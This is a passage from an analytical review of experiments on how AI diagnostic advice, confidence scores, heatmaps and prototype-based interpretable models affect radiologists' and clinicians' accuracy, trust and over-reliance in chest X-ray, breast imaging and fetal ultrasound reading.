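| **Radiologists** | 3.1 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| **Other physicians** | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |

Boxes detectably helped radiologists only when the stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that high-confidence boxes particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were particularly sceptical of low-confidence prototypes. The pattern is tentative because it only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the estimated effect for radiologists was in the same direction at high confidence as at low confidence.

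Another difficulty is that the explanations changed along with the confidence score. To imitate a realistic system, the researchers gave high-confidence advice tighter boxes and textbook examples as prototypes, and low-confidence advice looser boxes and subtler examples. A non-radiologist may have needed the tight box to see what the advice referred to, regardless of the score, and a radiologist may have disliked the subtle example more than the low score.

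The scores could not help the physicians decide which advice to doubt. Prinster and colleagues drew each score at random from the whole numbers between 65 and 94. By their description, the draw did not depend on whether the advice was right, so advice marked 92% was as likely to be wrong as advice marked 67%. If every number was equally likely, low scores averaged 72% and high scores 87%, while the advice was right about 75% of the time in both ranges. The gaps of 3 and 12 points give an expected calibration error of 7.5 points over the two ranges.

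A physician could do no better than ignore such a score. Anyone who took a high number as a reason to agree would have accepted more good advice and more bad advice. The experiment can therefore show, at most, how physicians react to a number on the screen. It offers no evidence on whether a calibrated score would help them. Testing that would require wrong advice to have lower scores, on average, than right advice. The experiment also did not show any physician the advice without a score.

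### Arrows on the X-ray

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared advice with and without an explanation, which Prinster's design does not do. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they recruited 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Each participant read eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. On half of the X-rays, arrows explained the advice by pointing to the area that had led to it. The advice was labelled as coming from an AI system for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for the rest, but the same human experts had prepared all of it.

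Arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are too close to show that non-radiologists benefited more. Radiologists were already right on most cases, so they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. Both groups did best with arrows and the AI label, when non-radiologists were right 87% of the time and radiologists 95%.

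All the advice in the 2023 experiment was correct, however, so Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted all of it without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that arrows reduce under-reliance on correct advice, but the experiment didn't test over-reliance on wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues chose to test this ideal case, and they expected that their participants would have followed wrong advice too, as those in 2021 often had.

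Arrows changed physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by no more than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, even among the non-radiologists, who agreed with the advice more often and rated it more highly. As in Prinster's experiment, the explanation affected physicians' actions more than their reported feelings.

### Checking the advice against similar images

Arrows and boxes show a physician where to look, but the physician still has to decide whether the diagnosis fits. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes software meant to help with that decision. It shows the AI's diagnosis next to four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. The "two factors" are the AI retrieving suitable images and the physician recognising the same disease in the new X-ray. If the AI has wrongly diagnosed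 a collapsed lung, the physician should notice that the four collapsed lungs look different from the patient's.

The method resembles a prototype explanation but uses four examples instead of one. Solomon and colleagues tested it on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Three X-rays came without AI advice, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and the similar images. The advice and heatmaps came from a real neural network, and the researchers selected X-rays so that the network was right on two-thirds of them. The table's last column combines the other two in that proportion.

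| What the physician saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and similar images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the similar images than with the heatmap or the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues describe the result as an overall accuracy of 70%, but that figure covers only the images the AI got right. Its margin of error runs from 57% to 81%, which easily includes the results for the other two. Most of the improvement over unaided reading came from the AI's diagnosis.

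Physicians who were unsure of their answers seemed to gain more. Their accuracy was about 30% with similar images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heatmap. These figures come from part of a small experiment, and the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the images, so the images may have changed who counted as unsure.

A method designed for checking the AI should help when the AI is wrong, but here the similar images made no difference. Solomon and colleagues conclude from the second-to-last column that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI errs, since they did as well with wrong advice as with none, but the figures don't establish this. Without advice, physicians were right on only 24% of those images, so they usually had no correct diagnosis to abandon. Accuracy would stay the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, or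 if she spotted the AI's error but picked another wrong option from the list. Prinster's experiment is more informative on this point, because physicians got the same X-rays right when the advice was correct.

### Explanations drawn by experts

The two experiments also gave different results on which kind of explanation works better. Prinster's physicians did better with boxes than with an example, while Solomon's did about equally well with heatmaps and with examples. One likely reason is that three radiologists drew Prinster's boxes and chose the examples to suit the advice, whereas the network produced Solomon's heatmaps, and heatmaps often mark the wrong place. When the AI was right, Solomon's radiologists were accurate about 50% of the time with a heatmap and 60% with the diagnosis alone. The heatmaps may have distracted them, but 25 radiologists are too few to be sure.

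The prototypes that experts made for Prinster's experiment also differ from those a real model uses. When an interpretable model for mammography or fetal ultrasound works by comparing the image with stored examples, a poor match can reveal a poor answer. In Prinster's experiment, the example was added after the diagnosis, and no comparison had been made.

Kayser and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested heatmaps and written explanations with 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays, and found that it mattered whether the explanation was correct. Such differences may partly explain why results vary so much across medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, included 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change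 in six and got worse in two.

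## Breast images read with AI confidence scores

The confidence scores in Prinster's chest X-ray experiment were random, so they could not help a physician recognise wrong advice. Several experiments on breast images used scores from working models, which might help. The earlier experiment on automation bias with mammograms (breast X-rays) measured the harm that such scores would need to prevent.

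Radiologists grade breast images on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) scale. Category 1 is a normal image, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely to be cancer. Categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

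| Radiologists' experience | Right category, correct suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

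Dratsch proposed several safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. They included showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, but his experiment tested neither. The experiment also used different mammograms for correct and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from harder images.

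### Cancers the AI did not mark

A later experiment avoided that problem by giving readers the same images with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The product displayed only regions that scored 10 or more.

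In 14 of the cases the AI had missed a cancer. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers when reading alone, but only 39% with the AI. With the AI, readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second, which suggests a less thorough search. A confidence score attached to each mark offers little protection here, because regions the AI fails to mark have no score.

By contrast, readers did better with the AI on 14 cases without cancer in which it had wrongly marked something. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these mammograms, on which the AI displayed scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them and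 so improved their decisions, but nobody read the images with the marks and without the scores. Readers may also have become less willing to call women back for tests in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

Taib and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them, so their experiment does not measure the AI's overall benefit. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their viewing time on suspicious areas.

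### Clinicians shown more information at each stage

Olya Rezaeian, Alparslan Emrah Bayrak and Onur Asan came closer to testing the score itself by showing clinicians the AI's advice first without the score and then with it. They recruited 28 clinicians in the United States: 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six people in other breast cancer care roles. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, with advice from a neural network that was right about 81% of the time.

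All the clinicians went through five stages of ten images each, in the same order. They worked without AI in the first stage and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third stage added the AI's probability for each of the three diagnoses, the fourth added the tumour's location, and the fifth divided that location into areas of high and low confidence. After seeing each piece of advice, clinicians rated how much they trusted and agreed with it. They were assigned the AI's diagnosis unless they disagreed, in which case they entered their own.

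The table combines results from *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) and *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). Trust, mental demand and stress are average ratings on five-point scales.

| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress |
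|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 73.6% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | 2.98 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| The same, with location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Clinicians were more accurate with any of these displays than alone, but they never matched the AI's own accuracy of 81%. Adding the probabilities changed clinicians' accuracy by only half a percentage point, though with so few clinicians, the true effect could be a gain or loss of up to about 5 percentage points. The probabilities also lowered clinicians' rating of the AI's accuracy by 0.3 points.

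Accuracy fell by about 7 points once the display included the tumour's location. A network produced these markings, whereas radiologists drew the boxes in Prinster's experiment. Because the stages came in a fixed order, fatigue or a harder set of images could also explain the drop. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage, and stress rose significantly only when the location first appeared. Clinicians spent about 50% longer on each image with the fullest display than with the diagnosis alone. Rezaeian and colleagues concluded that the simplest display was the best of the four.

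### High and low stated confidence

Rezaeian and colleagues also compared results from the same experiment by the size of the score. They called the AI's confidence high if its top probability was at least 90%, and low otherwise, and compared each group with the advice that came without a probability. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and significance for accuracy is discussed below.

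| Change from advice without a score | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (points) | −0.16* | +0.10 |
| Agreement with the AI (points) | −0.19* | +0.11 |
| Time per image | about 50% longer* | about 5% shorter |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | −8.7 | −1.5 |

Clinicians were more cautious when confidence scores were low, and the low scores may have caused this. High scores had no clear effect on trust, although the abstract says they increased it substantially.

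According to the abstract, high confidence also led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. That claim rests on a p-value of 0.020 for the 1.5-point drop under high confidence, while the 8.7-point drop under low confidence has a p-value of 0.675. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) If both p-values were correct, the first estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the second. In the other rows the two estimates are about equally precise, and the accuracy row fits that pattern if its p-values are exchanged. The researchers therefore probably swapped them by mistake, which would mean that accuracy fell detectably when confidence was low but not when it was high. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026) repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version.

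The model produced the confidence scores, and it is likely to give lower scores to images that are hard for people too. Harder images alone could lower accuracy, agreement and trust and make clinicians slower, so a fall in accuracy at low confidence would not mean that low scores harm decisions. Separating the effect of the score from that of the image would require showing some clinicians the same image and advice without the score.

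### Certainty of 70 to 80%

Radiologists say that AI confidence scores change their minds. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) studied 200 breast lesions in BI-RADS category 4, which covers suspicious findings that are usually biopsied. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant and 101 benign. Four radiologists classified cropped images of the lesions without information about the patients. They then saw a heatmap, followed by the AI's prediction with its certainty as a percentage, and could change their answer after each step.

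The radiologists were right on 75.0% of the lesions when working alone, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with all the aids. The gain from working alone to having all the aids was statistically significant and amounted to between five and six more correct answers per 200 lesions. The network alone was right on about 73%, so the human-AI team did better than either the average radiologist or the AI. Of the changes radiologists made to their answers, 64% were for the better.

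All four said the certainty affected their trust in the prediction, and that a certainty of 70 to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise their first answer. If the score is calibrated, that is a reasonable point at which to start revising. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI gives its answer a calibrated score of 75%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right (0.75 × 0.25 each). If the score is 90%, the AI is three times as likely as the radiologist to be right when they disagree (0.90 × 0.25 against 0.10 × 0.75).

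The more certain a radiologist feels, the higher the AI's confidence score should be before the radiologist defers to it. But Jungmann and colleagues took the percentage directly from the network's output, so the network may have been correct rather less than 75% of the time when it displayed 75%.

The experiment cannot show that the confidence percentage improved anyone's decisions, because the radiologists always saw it with the prediction and could have gained as much from the prediction alone. When they read the same images twice without AI, six weeks apart, each radiologist's two sets of answers showed only fair to moderate agreement. The reported figures imply that each changed their answer on roughly 20 to 35% of the lesions, far more than the 2.8% by which accuracy rose.

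The heatmap had little effect on its own, and changes that radiologists made after seeing only the heatmap were wrong more often than right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment in which heatmaps helped more. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations in which the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed 36% of the altered recommendations when they saw them before reading the images themselves, and 18% when they also saw a heatmap. Reading the images first helped little, since without a heatmap they still switched to the altered recommendation in 34% of cases.

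The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after viewing every image twice. The altered advice may also have been unusually easy to catch. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original answer, they would sometimes have contradicted the altered recommendation. When a model makes its own mistake, both come from the same faulty calculation.

### Wrong percentages

A score meant to warn readers about bad advice can itself mislead them. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 radiology residents and 15 invented patients. The residents read a written description of each patient and her scans, followed by the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" with a percentage and a short interpretation. For each patient, some residents saw a percentage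 that fitted the description, and the others saw one 33 to 80 points off. The residents then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up and routine annual screening.

| Residents | Right choice, fitting percentage | Right choice, wrong percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, with a completed breast imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the patient had cancer and the percentage was too low, early residents chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the percentage fitted.

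Both groups noticed when the AI's estimate did not fit. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it fitted and 1 when it did not. The early residents' median fell only from 4 to 3, and many of them followed estimates that they trusted less. They may have doubted the estimate without having a firm enough opinion of their own to replace it.

Every resident saw a percentage, so the experiment does not show whether a correct percentage was better than none. The percentages can hardly have mattered to the advanced residents, who did about equally well with correct and wrong ones. The wrong percentages were very far off, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images. A description may make it easier to notice that a percentage does not fit, because someone else has already found the lesion and described its features.

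### Residents who became more confident

Advice can also change a reader's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) measured both. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging graded 223 breasts and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their own earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI system. The system marked suspicious regions and gave one of four levels, from no findings to high suspicion, a coarser signal than a percentage.

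The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and their BI-RADS category in 9.7%. Their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%. The share in which the resident chose the same category as two expert radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That low starting figure also helps interpret the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced readers were right 80% of the time when the AI's suggestions were correct. If such readers seldom find the exact category alone, the suggestions probably accounted for part of that accuracy. The comparison is rough because the images and readers were different.

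If a second opinion agrees with a reader's answer, that answer is more likely to be right, and the reader should feel surer of it. The residents' increase in confidence would be justified if it came mainly in readings that matched the experts', but the overall figures do not show whether it did. The residents' own explanations are not reassuring. In 83% of the readings where only confidence changed, they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment, and in just 6% they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

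When residents changed the category, 131 changes brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away. The gain was clearest for the breasts that experts had placed in category 4 or 5. Residents put 72% of these readings in the same range without the AI and 82% with it, with no increase in false alarms. That could matter to patients, because doctors consider a biopsy for breasts in this range. But the result is based on only about 30 breasts, and the experts' opinion is not proof of cancer.

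The residents never read the images a second time without AI, so nobody knows how many answers they would have changed anyway. A second look, four more weeks of training or the sight of their own earlier answers could each have made them more confident. The changes in category do suggest that the AI had some influence. When the AI reported no findings, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times, and when it reported high suspicion, they raised it 63 times and lowered it three times. A careful second look might have led to changes in the same directions, though perhaps less consistently.

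## Models built to be interpretable, in mammography and fetal ultrasound

The heatmaps in the breast imaging experiments were post hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people making high-stakes decisions need models that are interpretable from the start instead of such explanations.

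Her main objection is that a post hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful to the model, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. The explanation must therefore sometimes misdescribe the model. For example, one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's outputs, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without using race.

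Heatmaps have a different weakness: they leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither helps a user see why the network would choose one label over the other.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful measurements, though developers often defend them on that ground. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in records from Broward County, Florida, about as well as the opaque model COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests the same may hold elsewhere, because a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. That is a conjecture, and even if it is right, the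 simple model may be hard to find.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist, whereas a judge can follow a rule about age. Neural networks are also much better than older methods at extracting useful features from pixels. Rudin accepts that image tasks need neural networks, but she argues that a network can be interpretable if it works the way experts explain images to each other, by pointing to a part of the image and saying what it resembles.

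### How a prototype network works

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. Rudin's group built one for mammograms, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, describe. A radiologist first has to locate a mass in the breast. IAIA-BL then classifies the margin, or edge, of the mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer. It works in five steps:

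1. Ordinary neural network layers divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describe each patch with 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with each of 11 prototypes, which are patches from training images described in the same way. It takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares it and adds up the squares to get a distance, d. The similarity is log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
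3. For each prototype, the network averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities.
4. For each type of margin, it multiplies the 11 averages by weights and adds them up. Softmax turns the three totals into probabilities.
5. A second weighted sum turns the three totals into a chance of cancer.

Suppose there were only one prototype for each type of margin, and one patch to compare. In the total for each type, the weights start at 1 for that type's prototype and −1 for the others, and training then adjusts them. With the starting weights, the total for "spiculated" in the table is 2.4 − 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.6.

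| Margin type | Distance to its prototype | Similarity | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 96% |
| Indistinct | 1 | 0.7 | −1.8 | 3% |
| Circumscribed | 10 | 0.1 | −3.0 | 1% |

The software can display each prototype next to the matching part of the new image and show how similar they are. These comparisons produce the network's answer, unlike the examples that experts picked for Prinster's chest X-rays. In Pratt School of Engineering's *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022), Rudin compares the network to an estate agent who values a house by naming similar roofs nearby and how much they added to the price, whereas a heatmap is like an agent who says only that the roof and the garden mattered.

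However, the first step is as opaque as in any other neural network. A radiologist can see that the network rated two patches as similar, but not why their 512 numbers are alike.

The last step is open to inspection. IAIA-BL calculates its cancer score from the three totals:

cancer score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

Even a formula this short takes some care to interpret. A radiologist might question the −10 weight for fuzzy edges, because the same Duke article lists them among the best predictors of cancer. The weight is not necessarily a mistake, since the three totals tend to rise and fall together and a fuzzy edge still counts against cancer less than a sharp one.

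### Training on a radiologist's drawings

Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, an existing prototype network that had worked well for identifying birds. It seemed accurate on mammograms, but it often relied on tissue outside the mass. Such tissue can help a network predict correctly for the wrong reason. For instance, dense breast tissue is a clue to a patient's age, and a network that relies on such clues may fail at another hospital.

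A radiologist therefore drew the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. During training, the developers penalised the network whenever a prototype matched something outside the drawn area, or matched any part of a mass with a different type of margin. They also replaced each prototype with the closest real patch from the training images, so that the software could display it.

The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet, an opaque network and the radiologists who had labelled the images. The first two columns of figures give the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column shows how much of the image region that most affected the model's answer lay inside the mass.

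| | Margin type | Cancer | Area inside the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 | 94% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | not reported | 51% |
| Opaque network | 0.947 | 0.87 | 45% or 53% |
| Radiologists | not reported | 0.91 | not reported |

IAIA-BL classified margins as well as the opaque network did, which supports Rudin's view that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. It scored slightly lower on cancer. The test set had fewer than 80 images, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

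The opaque network's figures in the last column come from two heatmap methods of a kind that Rudin considers unreliable, so they are weak evidence that the network used the wrong tissue. IAIA-BL's figure drops to 41% when only the part of the margin that the radiologist drew counts as relevant.

A better cancer estimate might not change much in practice, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. They would recommend one whether a model put the chance at 5% or 95%. Barnett and colleagues argue that a model therefore has to give reasons to influence the decision.

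### Right place, wrong answer

IAIA-BL did much worse on images from outside Duke. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested it on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes detection software. The area under the curve for margin type fell from 0.95 on the Duke images to 0.63 on Emory's and 0.70 on iCAD's. The opaque network did about as badly, at 0.68 and 0.72. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because one radiologist had labelled all the Duke images and several had labelled the others.

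IAIA-BL's figure for cancer at Emory was 0.74. The results section gives 0.84, but only 0.74 fits the average fall the paper reports. With the cut-off the researchers had chosen at Duke, IAIA-BL classed 65 of 76 harmless masses at Emory as malignant, compared with 43 for the opaque network. Each model missed one of the 27 cancers.

IAIA-BL still relied on the right part of the image. The share of the relevant area inside the mass was 100% at Emory, where radiologists had drawn looser boxes around the masses, and 92% at iCAD. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which fit a clinician's expectations, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. An explanation from IAIA-BL can be both and still accompany a wrong answer. A radiologist at Emory who checked only that the model had used the mass would have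 accepted many mistakes. To catch them, the radiologist would have had to judge whether the margins really looked alike.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

The Duke article predicted that people working with IAIA-BL would be able to recognise when it was wrong, and why. The group has published only a small trial of this. In *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, Ou, Barnett and colleagues had three people assess 75 patients with and without the model. All three were co-authors of the paper, and only one was a radiologist.

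The radiologist's cancer estimates did not change with the AI's help. A physicist's estimates got worse when the AI was wrong, which is when the explanations should have helped most. A computer science student's estimates improved whether the AI was right or wrong. Three readers are too few for any general conclusion, as Ou and colleagues say.

The readers' comments were more informative. The network sometimes confused readers by giving low similarity scores to masses they thought looked very similar, and its two closest examples sometimes came from the same patient. Both problems would have been hard to spot in an opaque model, so interpretability did help the developers.

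Ou and colleagues planned a larger reader study, but none appears to have been published by December 2026. The group has continued to develop the model. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) added prototypes of different sizes, from coarse to fine. *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from three types of margin to all five in the BI-RADS system.

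Four older experiments give a reason to doubt Duke's prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others got the same predictions without the formula.

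Participants who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

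Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Two further experiments fit that explanation. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model. In the last experiment, the formula again made their corrections worse, but this effect largely disappeared among participants who saw a message that the apartment was unusual. The message did roughly what Tomsett and colleagues wanted from an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, it was always right, while a real warning system would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones.

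These participants were laypeople reading a formula, and a radiologist comparing images might react differently. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype-based network for breast ultrasound with nine radiologists and 120 masses, half of them malignant. The network combined three types of ultrasound image and showed radiologists its overall estimate of cancer risk, along with six scores for how much individual prototypes had contributed. Junior radiologists tended to do better with its help, and senior ones became more confident. The radiologists saw the estimate and the scores together, so either could have caused the improvement.

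### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, published by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues in November 2025, reports an experiment at the University of Oxford. Nine sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced) from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head.

The clinicians made their estimates in three stages, at least a day apart. In the first they worked alone. In the second they saw a prototype-based network's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third they also saw the explanation, which showed regions of the image beside similar regions from training images of known age. The network was a version of ProtoPNet with 65 prototypes, too many to display. The researchers removed its smaller weights so that four prototypes accounted for 80%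 of an average prediction, so the clinicians did not see all of the model's reasoning even though the model was built to be interpretable.

| What the clinician saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 23.5 days |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 days |
| Image, prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

The prediction clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days when explanations were added was not statistically significant. A simple calculation from the ten clinicians' individual changes puts the effect of explanations between 4.5 days better and 1.7 days worse. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because everyone saw the explanations last.

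The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. They were working without their usual method, which is to measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. Nobody is trained to judge gestational age by eye, so they were probably more willing to accept advice than in their normal work.

Explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust ratings. Their average confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

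### Appropriate reliance on a numerical estimate

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of estimates that fell within the model's range, and it went from 70% with predictions to 73% with explanations. Weight of advice is how far the clinician moved towards the model, as a share of the original gap:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

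A clinician who first estimates 20 weeks, sees a prediction of 24 and settles on 23 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations. Neither change was significant.

To decide whether reliance was appropriate, the researchers counted the model's advice as good when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate. They could not simply sort advice into correct and incorrect, because an estimate in days is almost never exactly right.

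| | Clinician moved towards the model | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model was closer to the truth** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model was not closer** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

By this definition, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions with predictions and 69.2% with explanations. The difference was again not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

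The definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a correct answer and, like the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, starts from what the person would have said alone. But it ignores how far the clinician moved, so a change of one day towards a much better estimate counts as appropriate. It can also misclassify a good decision. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, the clinician first estimates 28 and the model estimates 33. If the clinician then settles on 30, the final estimate is exactly right, but the change counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than that of the clinician's first estimate.

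### Clinicians who did worse with explanations

Individual clinicians varied widely around this average. Six made smaller errors when they saw explanations and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Changes of about a day could easily be chance, and the larger changes may partly be chance too, since nobody repeated the second stage to measure how much a clinician's error varies under the same conditions.

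For some clinicians, the change in error followed from how much they used the model. One of the two who improved by 7.1 days agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and wrote that seeing the area the model used had improved "my level of trust and understanding". Another, whose error grew by 4.4 days, went from 97% agreement to 69%. This clinician wrote that they had stopped revealing the model's predictions because the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model on only about a third of images, both before and after seeing explanations.

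Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted which clinicians would improve, so a hospital could not have used those facts to decide which staff should see explanations.

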